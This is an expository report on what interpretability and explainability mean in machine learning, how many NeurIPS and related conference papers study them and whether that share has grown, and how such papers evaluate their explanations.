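# Interpretability and explainability research at machine-learning conferences, and what counts as an explanation

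## What interpretability and explainability mean

Researchers in interpretability and explainability try to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Some build models that a person can read directly, while others explain models that nobody can read. Both kinds of work appear every year at the large machine-learning conferences, but the researchers who present it do not agree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean or on what an explanation has to achieve.

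### Models and black boxes

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a prediction that the applicant will repay. Programmers choose the function's general form, but a training procedure sets its adjustable numbers, called parameters, by altering them until the outputs fit a large set of past examples. A small model may have a dozen parameters, each attached to a named quantity such as income. A large neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, can have billions. Someone with a copy of the network can inspect every parameter and repeat every calculation and still not understand why it predicted that a particular applicant would not repay.

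A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that a model can be a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used in parole and bail decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Publishing the formula could let people understand a model that is only secret, but it would do little to help them understand a large neural network.

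### Two approaches to one loan decision

Suppose a bank wants a model to decide loan applications and restricts the training procedure to short lists of rules. The resulting model might refuse anyone who has recently missed a payment, refuse anyone whose debts are large for their income, and approve everyone else. This model is interpretable because a refused applicant can find the rule that applied, see that nothing else entered into the decision, and check whether the bank's record of a missed payment is correct. Interpretable models can also take other forms. Rudin describes them as constrained in form, with the constraint depending on the field. A lender, for example, might require only that the predicted risk never falls as debts rise.

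The bank could instead train a large neural network on all its customer data and, after the network refuses the applicant, use a separate method to explain the decision. The method might run slightly altered copies of the application through the network, record which changes turn the refusal into an approval, and report that the missed payment counted most. That report is a post hoc explanation. The applicant may read much the same sentence as with the rule list, but it is now a summary of the network's behaviour, which could be wrong, rather than the rule that decided the case.

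The post hoc approach has the advantage of leaving the model unchanged, so its builders can get an explanation without giving up predictive performance, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Rudin denies that using an interpretable model instead would usually reduce performance, at least where the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that researchers have split into two literatures because they treat the approaches as substitutes, when each could make up for shortcomings of the other.

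Explanations also differ in scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call an explanation local if it gives the reasons for one decision, such as a rejected loan, and global if it describes general patterns. The refused applicant wants a local explanation, while a regulator who suspects that the bank disadvantages a whole neighbourhood needs a global one. The rule list provides both, since the whole model fits on a page and each decision follows from one line. For a neural network, a local explanation can reveal little about the model's general behaviour. Lipton's example is the saliency map, a heat map over an image that marks the pixels that would most change the output if altered. It holds only for that image, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

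### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. If the bank's network relied on the applicant's postcode, a report that attributes the decision to the missed payment would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on human-written explanations, generates text to accompany it. This training rewards text that sounds like a human reason but does not tie the text to the decision.

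An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model computes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce the model's predictions quite accurately even though the model does not use race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model that included race to the scores of the COMPAS program and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

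Rudin goes further and argues that every post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She adds that if an explanation is right nine times in ten, its reader cannot trust it, because any given case may be one it gets wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation approximates the model and therefore loses information, but they want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree and establish for which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use. Rudin's argument is sound for the model as a whole, but it does not show that the explanation of any one decision is false, and it is much weaker if someone can tell the reliable cases from the others.

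Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that models considered interpretable should be scrutinised. Researchers had treated attention, a mechanism by which a language model weights the words of its input, as interpretable by design, until later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because they would already need to understand the model. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. In a hypothetical case, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they can tell from the highlighting when to trust the output, but none of the highlights accurately explains what the model did.

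### Two words without fixed meanings

Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Expert witnesses who gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on AI in 2017 sometimes used the two words interchangeably, according to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024). In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven of fifteen participants regarded them as interchangeable. Those who distinguish the terms do so in different ways. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) associates explainability with a model's internal procedures. Another review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), calls a model interpretable when its mechanism is obvious from its internal structure, but then uses the two words interchangeably.

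Usage varies partly by research community. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 for words such as "explain" and examined the words that appeared nearby. At NeurIPS these were words like "methods" and "algorithms". At the main computational linguistics conference they were more often "features", "examples" and "words", which the researchers thought suggested a greater interest in how particular inputs led to particular outputs. Word counts are weak evidence of what people meant, but these fit a complaint in the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretable models, and vice versa. Rudin notes that many papers on interpretable models have neither word in the title. Searching for either term therefore cannot sort papers by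 approach, and it misses some papers entirely.

In this report, an interpretable model is one whose decision logic is simple enough by design for a person to read and follow. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. "Interpretability research" on its own means the whole field, including work that its authors call explainability.

### Lipton's taxonomy

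Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, took the confusion as a sign that "interpretability" refers to several things. He sorted the properties that researchers had proposed as interpretability into two groups, transparency and post hoc explanations. He described transparency as the opposite of being a black box and divided it into three senses.

- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Later researchers also apply the word to explanations, asking whether a reader can predict the output from them.
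- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for all patients whose blood pressure exceeds a certain value.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up its inputs with a weight on each, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

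A model can be transparent in one sense and opaque in another, which undermines the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs is algorithmically transparent, but no one can understand the whole model at once. If engineers have processed the inputs heavily to make it accurate, its parts lose their meaning too. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. Lipton concludes that a claim of interpretability means little until the person making it says which sense they mean.

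The reasons for wanting interpretability are just as mixed. Lipton lists five: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Trust can mean confidence that a model predicts well, which test results can supply without interpretation, or confidence about which cases it gets wrong. Researchers who hope to learn about causes from a model can get at most hypotheses to test by experiment, because the model learns associations. Transferability is a model's ability to keep working when conditions change. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern.

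A model can be informative without revealing how it works. For example, a diagnostic model may help a doctor by showing similar past cases. Fairness requires more, since a person who wants to challenge a decision needs reasons specific enough to be proved false. These aims can also conflict, because disclosing the factors behind a credit score helps applicants contest a refusal but also shows them what to manipulate. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, told its customers that it chose a simple statistical model partly for interpretability. Applicants can raise such a score without becoming any more able to repay, by requesting higher credit limits while spending no more than before.

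### When a decision needs an explanation

Lipton observed that, across all five motives, people ask for interpretability when the score that a model's builders optimise, usually accuracy on test data, leaves out something that matters in use. Doshi-Velez and Kim made a general claim from the same observation. They define interpretability as a system's ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and argue that the need for it comes from an incomplete specification of the problem. For example, a bank can state precisely that it wants to predict repayment, but it cannot list every form of discrimination it wants to avoid, so it cannot train the model against all of them or test for them all. An explanation can help someone notice problems that the specification left out.

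Incompleteness differs from uncertainty because it can't be quantified. Engineers can put a figure on the error in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they can't do that for a consideration nobody wrote down. Doshi-Velez and Kim find incompleteness in a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment, and in safety testing, where no one can list every situation a complex system will meet. Some systems need no explanation, either because their errors do little harm or because, like aircraft collision avoidance, they have been studied and used long enough for people to trust them.

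The argument accounts well for why people demand explanations of loans and prison sentences and not of postcode sorting, but it is less informative about what they should receive. The definition makes interpretability depend on the audience and does not mention faithfulness, yet only a faithful explanation could expose the gap that creates the need, and a merely plausible one would hide it. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that they lack a formal definition of explanation, a problem philosophers have worked on for much longer. They propose to make progress by testing explanations on tasks and on people, at several levels of realism.

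### NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

Much of this debate takes place at conferences, which serve the role in machine learning that journals serve in many other sciences. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in 1987 and used the abbreviation NIPS until 2018. The Korea Times' *LG Uplus advances smartphone AI with breakthrough papers at top global conference* (2026) lists NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as the top three AI conferences. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* invites work on subjects from robotics and optimisation to neuroscience but does not list interpretability as a topic, so researchers submit interpretability papers under other topics.

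The main track is the most important one at NeurIPS. The conference limits submissions to nine pages of content and hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other. Authors answer the reviews before the organisers decide which papers to accept, and the conference publishes the reviews of accepted papers. Evaluations and datasets share a separate track, and position papers have another.

Workshops follow the main conference and are less formal. Each lasts a day and covers one subject, and those that take papers issue their own calls. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals. According to *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, workshops are for discussing work in progress, and their papers do not enter the proceedings. Authors may later submit the same work to the main track, so a count that combines the two can include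 one piece of research twice. MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich, counts its own papers separately, with 94 in the main track and 16 in workshops at NeurIPS 2026. A count of main-track papers alone can miss influential work, which sometimes appears only in a workshop. Lipton presented *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* at an ICML workshop in 2016.

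## How many NeurIPS papers are about interpretability, and whether their share has grown

Estimates of how many NeurIPS papers are about interpretability range from under 1% of the main track to almost 6%. Most of the gap comes from how people count, though the year also makes some difference. The number of such papers has risen many times over since 2015, but NeurIPS has grown so much that their share has not clearly risen.

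Most of the evidence comes from the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its researchers have published two series. The earlier one counts papers by their titles and ends in 2022. The later one uses a broader list of keywords and covers several conferences. A separate group searched the abstracts of papers from 2023 and 2024. The three counts use slightly different definitions of the field, so their numbers can't simply be joined into one series.

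### Papers counted by title, 2015 to 2022

Ngo and Sakhaee (2022) published the title series up to 2021 in *Technical AI Ethics*, a chapter of the AI Index. In the next year's chapter, also called *Technical AI Ethics*, Ngo (2023) added 2022 and left the earlier figures unchanged. Both chapters define the field much as this report does. The researchers searched the titles of accepted main-track papers for keywords, then added the papers from workshops they considered related.

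The chart shows only counts. The shares below are each year's main-track count divided by the approximate number of main-track papers NeurIPS accepted that year, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Year | Main-track papers, by title | Papers from related workshops | Total | Accepted main-track papers (approx.) | Share of main track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | at most 2 | not separated | 2 | 400 | at most 0.5% |
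| 2016 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 570 | 1.1% |
| 2017 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 680 | 0.7% |
| 2018 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 1,010 | 0.7% |
| 2019 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1,430 | 0.4% |
| 2020 | 19 | 4 | 23 | 1,900 | 1.0% |
| 2021 | 18 | 23 | 41 | 2,340 | 0.8% |
| 2022 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 2,670 | 0.9% |

The chart does not separate main-track from workshop papers in 2015, so the first row lists both papers as main-track. The other rows match the chapter's text, where Ngo reports that the number of main-track papers grew by a third in 2022 while the total fell.

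These counts underestimate the size of the whole field, probably by a lot. They miss papers whose titles use neither of the field's two names, a problem Rudin points out. The chapters also separately count causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, with "causal" and "counterfactual" among its keywords. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what small change to the input would have changed the model's output. For example, a refused borrower might learn that a slightly higher income would have been enough. A paper with "counterfactual explanation" in its title would match a causal inference keyword, although it belongs to interpretability research.

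The search may have missed a larger proportion of papers in some years than in others, which would distort the trend, because authors adopt new names for their work. A group that described its method in 2016 as "visualising" a network might describe the same kind of work in 2022 as "interpretability". The title count would then rise without any change in what people were studying.

### Why the count rose much more than the share

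The number of main-track interpretability papers rose twelvefold from 2015 to 2022, from 2 to 24. The main track itself grew 6.7 times, from about 400 papers to about 2,670, while interpretability's share of it grew 1.8 times, from 0.5% to 0.9%. The twelvefold increase is the product of these two factors, so more than half of it comes from the growth of NeurIPS.

Even the remaining factor of 1.8 depends on starting in 2015. With 2016 as the starting year, the count quadruples but the share falls from 1.1% to 0.9%, while with 2019 the share doubles. With so few papers, one or two titles can change the result. At the 2022 rate, NeurIPS would have accepted three or four matching papers in 2015 instead of two, and chance could easily explain that difference.

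Combining years reduces this problem. The title search found 20 papers among roughly 2,660 (0.75%) from 2015 to 2018, and 67 among roughly 8,340 (0.80%) from 2019 to 2022. The difference is too small to count as growth, especially since the keywords may have become more fashionable.

The same charts suggest that a title search can detect a larger rise when there is one. Between 2018 and 2022, causal inference went from 16 main-track papers to 61, or from about 1.6% of the main track to 2.3%. Fairness and bias went from 16 papers to 71, or from about 1.6% to 2.7%. Interpretability's share went from 0.7% to 0.9%. In 2022 interpretability had 24 main-track papers and privacy had 27, the two lowest counts among the four topics Ngo tracked this way.

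Ngo and Sakhaee wrote that interpretability papers had increased at NeurIPS, especially in the main track. The number of papers had indeed risen, and more people were publishing on the subject, but this does not show that the machine-learning community was giving it a larger share of its attention.

### How workshops distort the totals

The totals including workshops vary much more erratically than the main-track counts. They rose from 6 in 2019 to 41 in 2021, then fell to 24 in 2022. The fall came entirely from workshops, whose contribution went from 23 papers to none while the main track gained six.

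The method makes such jumps likely. A main-track paper counts only if its title contains a keyword, but every paper at a workshop counts if someone has classed the workshop as related, so adding or losing one workshop can change the total by a couple of dozen papers. Organisers propose workshops afresh each year on themes that seem timely, and a workshop may be missing only because nobody proposed it or because NeurIPS preferred another. Ngo gives differences in workshop themes as a possible reason for the decline.

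The classification is also debatable. In discussing interpretability and causal reasoning, Ngo and Sakhaee name several workshops, including one in 2017 on transparent and interpretable machine learning in safety-critical settings and one in 2020 on algorithmic fairness "through the lens of causality and interpretability". The 2020 workshop could reasonably be counted under fairness, causal inference or interpretability. They also name two 2019 workshops on machine learning in decision-making, but the chart shows no interpretability workshop papers for that year. A zero therefore means that no workshop was assigned to the interpretability series, and workshops on medicine, finance or fairness could still have included many interpretability papers.

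Ngo notes that topics often move from workshops to the main track or to specialised conferences as they become mainstream. Workshop counts can therefore fall while a subject gains acceptance, and work that appears in both a workshop and the main track is counted twice. For these reasons, the main-track column is the better guide to the trend, even though it omits most of the early and informal work.

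### A broader search, 2019 to 2025

In 2024 the AI Index changed its method. *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) reported on papers about "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, security and safety, and "transparency and explainability". The team searched NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the general AI conference AAAI, and two smaller AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Software collected papers containing any of a list of keywords, and people then checked that each paper belonged in its category. A paper could belong to several categories.

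The keywords for transparency and explainability cover much more than interpretability research. They include "interpretability", "explainable AI" and "interpretable models", but also "audit", "causality", "causal reasoning" and "transparency". Reuel defines transparency to include developers' openness about their data and design choices, and treats explainability as part of it. A study of whether companies disclose their training data could therefore count without explaining how any model reaches its outputs. The list has no entry for saliency maps or for "attribution", the usual name for methods that score each input feature's contribution to an output.

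Reuel calls the papers "submissions", but the AI Index's *Responsible AI* (2025) gives the same numbers for 2019 to 2023 in a chart of accepted papers. "Accepted" must be right, given the published percentages. All responsible-AI papers together made up 13.8% of NeurIPS in 2023. If that were a share of the more than 12,000 submissions NeurIPS received that year, it would be about 1,700 papers, but the AI Index found only 992 responsible-AI papers at all six conferences.

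The chart breaks down each year's total by conference. Its NeurIPS figures appear to match those in the table, where the shares are again calculated from approximate main-track totals.

| Year | Transparency and explainability, six conferences | Of which NeurIPS | Share of NeurIPS main track (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 89 | 39 | 2.7% |
| 2020 | 134 | 54 | 2.8% |
| 2021 | 189 | 63 | 2.7% |
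| 2022 | 231 | 89 | 3.3% |
| 2023 | 393 | 183 | 5.7% |
| 2024 | 355 | 83 | 2.1% |
| 2025 | 405 | not given | not given |

The two series overlap from 2019 to 2022. In those four years, the title search found 67 main-track papers at NeurIPS and the broader search found 245, almost four times as many. Between 2019 and 2020, the share more than doubled in the title search, from 0.4% to 1.0%, but hardly changed in the broader search. This is a good reason to distrust any claim based on two adjacent years.

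In the broader series, the share appears to have risen slightly from 2019 to 2022, with all of the rise in 2022. The NeurIPS count then doubled in 2023 and fell by more than half in 2024. The combined count at the other five conferences rose by about 30% in 2024, from 210 to 272, so the fall in the six-conference total came entirely from NeurIPS.

Researchers are unlikely to have taken up the subject and dropped it that quickly, because papers take months to write and review, and the same people submit to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. There are similar jumps elsewhere in the data. Privacy papers at NeurIPS appear to have fallen from 160 to 71 in 2024, while security and safety papers doubled from 88 to 177. Across all responsible-AI topics, the share at NeurIPS fell from 13.8% to 9.0% in the same year that the share at ICML rose from 3.4% to 8.2%. These changes look more like the result of differences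 in how the team collected or checked papers than of shifts in what people studied, though the published figures cannot prove it. Whatever the cause, neither the 2023 peak nor the drop after it is reliable evidence of a trend.

### What the 2025 figures imply about the share

The AI Index's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 405 papers on transparency and explainability across the six conferences in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 and about four and a half times the 2019 total. It no longer breaks the topic down by conference, so the NeurIPS series ends in 2024. It still gives the share of all responsible-AI papers at each conference, which allows a rough estimate of how interpretability changed.

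The number of responsible-AI papers rose by 19% between 2024 and 2025, from 1,278 to 1,521, but their share of all papers fell at five of the six conferences, including NeurIPS, where it went from 9.0% to 8.0%. At ICLR it stayed at about 7.6%. There were 50 more papers on transparency and explainability, but this group grew more slowly than responsible AI overall, so its share of all papers at these conferences almost certainly fell that year.

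The 2026 edition of the AI Index describes the share of responsible-AI papers at the general conferences as flat since 2019, at around 8%, although the previous edition reported 13.8% at NeurIPS in 2023. Papers on transparency and explainability made up 27% of responsible-AI papers in both 2019 and 2025, after rising to 40% in 2023. If responsible-AI papers at NeurIPS had the same mix of topics as those at all six conferences together in 2025, about 2% of NeurIPS papers would have been on transparency and explainability. This estimate is rough, because the ethics conferences may have a different mix, but it is close to the 2.1% calculated for 2024 and gives no sign of growth since 2019.

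Between 2019 and 2025, the number of papers on transparency and explainability at the six conferences grew at about the same rate as the number on responsible AI as a whole. Papers on fairness and bias grew faster, increasing about eightfold from 57 to 462, as did papers on privacy and data governance, which increased more than sixfold from 39 to 248. Security and safety had the most papers in both years and quadrupled, to 641.

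### A search of abstracts, 2023 and 2024

In *Position*, an ICML paper, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers from 2023 and 2024 for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable". They then used a language model to select the papers whose main claim was to study the explainability of machine-learning models. This left 617 papers, most of which proposed new methods.

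The three conferences accepted roughly 15,500 main-track papers in those two years, so 617 papers is about 4%. The AI Index's broader series averages 3.7% for NeurIPS across 2023 and 2024, though its figures for the two years are very different. The similar results support the estimate of the field's general size, but the match may be partly luck. One search includes audits and causal reasoning and the other does not, so the searches could have found rather different sets of papers.

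Moshkovitz and colleagues also counted explainability papers at two more specialised conferences. They found 79 among 2,871 papers (2.8%) at CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, and 108 among 1,978 (5.5%) at ACL 2025, the main conference on computational linguistics. Explainability therefore seems to make up about twice as large a share of the work on language as of the work on images, at least at these specialised conferences. The figure for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which publish both kinds of work, falls between the two.

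Searching abstracts has an advantage over searching titles because an abstract has room to mention a paper's purpose. It also brings in many papers that use the words only in passing, which the second step is meant to remove. But that step can't recover papers the search missed, so an abstract that describes a saliency method without using any of the four words never reaches the language model. The researchers define explainability as post hoc explanation and distinguish it from interpretable models, which they say they prefer where feasible. If the language model applied this definition strictly, it would have rejected papers on rule lists and other interpretable models, and 617 would undercount the field as a whole.

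It is also unclear how often the model selected the right papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers to later questions about the selected papers and agreed with 22 (88%). This tested how well the model read papers already in the collection. Testing the selection would also require a sample of the papers it rejected. Selection errors could put the true share above or below 4%, though there would have to be many to bring it down to the 1% that a title search suggests.

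### How the counting method decides what belongs

Different search methods can classify the same paper differently. Suppose a researcher develops short lists of rules for predicting loan repayment and calls the paper "Optimal Rule Lists for Credit Risk". A title search would miss it. A search of abstracts would find it if the researcher describes the lists as interpretable, but a language model instructed to keep only papers on post hoc explanation may then discard it, even though most people in the field would count it as interpretability research.

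Suppose another researcher builds a more accurate classifier for X-rays and adds, in the last line of the abstract, that its results are "interpretable". A title search would miss the paper, but a search of abstracts without a second step would include it. Whether it should count is a matter of judgement, because interpretability is an advantage of the classifier, not the paper's subject. The AI Index's broader series might include a paper called "Testing Causality in Time Series" because of its keyword, unless a person removed it, but the paper would not belong in the abstract-based count.

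A fourth researcher traces the calculations inside a language model as it adds two numbers, and writes about "circuits" throughout the paper. This is mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations to describe the algorithm it carries out. If the paper uses none of the listed keywords, all three searches miss it.

Counting by declared subject area could solve that last problem, because authors usually choose an area when they submit a paper, and they know what it is about even if its title is obscure. But the count then depends on the list of areas. NeurIPS's 2026 call does not include interpretability among its topics, so a count based on them would find no interpretability papers. Even when a list does include it, a paper that explains a medical model could go under medicine if its authors have to pick one area. And if organisers add, split or rename an area,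 the count can change sharply from one year to the next with no change in the research.

The methods measure different things, and none of them is wrong. A title count finds papers presented as mainly about interpretability, but it misses many that do the same work under another name. The broader keyword count measures a wider concern with openness and accountability. The abstract count comes closest to measuring how many papers try to explain models, if the language model applies its criterion well.

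### Which comparisons over time are valid

The 24 NeurIPS papers from 2022 are not directly comparable with the 617 papers from 2023 and 2024, because the second number covers three conferences and two years. Comparing their shares, 0.9% and 4%, is fairer, but most of the difference between them comes from the search method. For NeurIPS 2022, the AI Index's broader search found 89 papers, 3.7 times as many as the 24 its title search found.

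Comparisons within one series are safer, as long as they use shares of the main track and average over several years. Measured this way, the title series shows almost no change between 2015–2018 and 2019–2022. In the broader series, the NeurIPS share was about 2.7% in 2019 and 2.1% in 2024, but the peak between them is hard to believe. The abstract search combines two neighbouring years, so it gives a single share and can't show a trend.

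Comparing raw counts is also valid, but only for questions about volume. The total across the six conferences rose from 89 to 405 in six years, which matters to organisers who need reviewers and to students who want to read everything on the subject. A funder who asks whether machine-learning researchers now give the subject higher priority needs the share of papers, and the evidence that this share has risen is weak.

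The published counts do not rule out a change within the field, since work on the internals of language models could have expanded while work on saliency maps shrank, leaving the total share unchanged. They also do not rule out growth since 2022 that the AI Index's unstable figures conceal. Settling the matter would require applying a single selection procedure to the abstracts of every NeurIPS since 2015, then having people check a sample of the papers it excluded as well as those it selected. Checking the excluded papers matters most for the early years, when authors may have described the same work in words that a search designed today would not include.

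## What interpretability papers do and how they are evaluated

Most explainability papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR propose a new method. More than half claim to test whether explanations are faithful to the model, but only about one in nine claims to test them on people. These figures come from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who analysed the 617 papers behind one of the estimates of the field's size above. They conclude that researchers have been inventing methods faster than they have worked out what the methods should achieve.

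### What 617 papers claim

After the keyword search, the researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to filter the results and then answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each remaining paper. One question was whether the paper claims to conduct a user study with real people. The questions cover only what a paper claims, because the researchers did not trust a language model to judge scientific merit. For example, a paper counts as testing faithfulness even if its test is poor.

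| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Shows a concrete use in experiments, such as debugging a model | 76% |
| Tests faithfulness | 56% |
| Is mainly about theory | 20% |
| Proposes a new metric for evaluating explanations | 17% |
| Formally defines interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| Runs a user study | 11% |
| Is mainly about concept-based explanations | 31% |
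| Is mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 19% |
| Is mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps | 18% |

Concept-based explanations describe a model in terms of ideas people might recognise, such as stripes or legal language, instead of single pixels or words. The category includes work on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent a model's internal activity with a few active features out of many. Feature attribution scores the input features themselves. The topics overlap, since a paper on sparse autoencoders may also be presented as mechanistic interpretability.

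The figures for each conference give some evidence of a shift toward mechanistic interpretability that total counts would not show. In one year, its share of explainability papers rose from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. Feature attribution's share fell from 18% to 11% at NeurIPS but barely changed at the other two. The ICLR figures are for 2024 and 2025, although the researchers say their papers are from 2023 and 2024. If the 617 papers include ICLR 2025, which was larger than ICLR 2023, explainability's share of all papers is probably slightly below the 4% estimated earlier.

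Half of the papers claim to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter about post hoc explanations of black boxes. The researchers' definition of explainability covers only post hoc explanation, so many papers that passed the filter evidently fall outside it. Since only 16% of the papers study models other than neural networks, at least a third must describe some kind of neural network as interpretable by construction. Few of those networks are likely to be as readable as a short list of rules.

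### How reliable the answers are

The researchers checked 25 of the model's more than 12,000 answers and accepted 22. If those 25 are a fair sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. The sample contains barely one answer per question, so it provides almost no information about the accuracy of any particular row in the table.

Errors matter most for the small percentages. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers that contain no formal definition, it would report definitions in 12% of papers even if none had one, so the true figure could be near zero despite the published 11%. The large percentages are more reliable. With a 12% error rate in both directions, the true share of papers proposing a new method would be about 86% instead of 77%, and the share testing faithfulness would be 58% instead of 56%. Accuracy probably varies by question,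 because a user study is easier to spot than a passage of mathematics that amounts to a definition. The results are similar across conferences, but the same model answered for all of them and could have made the same mistakes each time.

### Anecdotes, metrics and user studies

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 606 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, one in three evaluated it only by anecdote, and one in five ran a user study.

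Evaluating by anecdote means showing a few explanations, possibly hand-picked, that look sensible. Readers can't use such examples to tell a bad explanation from a bad model. If a saliency map for a photograph of a boat highlights the water, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the classifier recognises boats by the water around them. Nauta and colleagues therefore call for quantitative tests, which they organise under twelve properties of a good explanation.

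The two reviews' figures for user studies, one paper in five and later one in nine, don't establish a decline because the reviews drew on different sets of papers. Nauta and colleagues took their percentages from papers that introduced a method, at a wider range of conferences, while the later review includes papers that only analyse existing methods. The choice of conference alone may account for the gap. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to papers from CVPR and ACL in 2025, 19% of the CVPR papers and 20% of the ACL papers claimed a user study, almost the same as in the older review. The older review's finding that one paper in three relied on anecdotes has no later equivalent, because none of the 20 questions covered this.

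Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive. Some researchers also object to them on principle. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that users favour simple explanations close to what they already expected, so their ratings put methods that more closely reflect what the network does at a disadvantage. This is a good reason not to use people's approval as a measure of faithfulness, but it does not apply to studies of whether an explanation helps a doctor or an engineer do a task, which is the kind Moshkovitz and colleagues want.

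### A survey of people who use explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had worked with explanation methods. Of 43 respondents, nine had used only interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34. The team calls them "researchers and practitioners", but 24 worked in academia and only six in industry.

Feature attribution was the main subject of 18% of papers, but 24 of the 34 survey respondents used it, making it by far the most popular approach in the survey. They named 16 techniques for it. When asked why they chose their method, 18 respondents mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 mentioned its popularity, and only ten said that rigorous research supported it. Fifteen compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative metric and four ran a user study. Eight did not check whether the explanations were correct,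 and five of those eight assumed that they were because they matched expectations.

Fifteen of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work. Yet 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The researchers warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and cite earlier work in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 30% and 60%.

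Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that practitioners ignore quantitative metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. The survey did not ask about this, and the respondents may not have known which metrics existed.

### The case for definitions before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what they are for. Without a defined purpose, a researcher has no way to tell whether a method succeeded, and the next researcher cannot show that another method is better. They want the machine-learning community to give priority to definitions and evaluation, without ceasing to develop methods.

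Their complaint is clearest for settings that nobody knows how to choose. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to decide how many features may be active at once, and different choices yield different features. There is no definition of a "concept" that would determine the right number. A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, has a precise goal, which is to find the smallest change that alters the output, and someone can check whether a method has found it.

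Even a faithful explanation may be useless. A counterfactual can correctly tell a borrower that the bank would have approved the loan if she were ten years younger. A saliency map can correctly highlight a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found, without helping to determine what it is or what to do next. The researchers therefore want people who propose automated metrics to show that a better score leads to better decisions on a particular task. They condense their advice into a checklist for papers:

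- Define precisely what the explanation is meant to achieve, and for whom.
- Make claims that an experiment could refute.
- Test faithfulness in a way that suits the stated goal, and don't treat a picture as proof.
- Describe a real use, not a vague benefit such as "helps trust".
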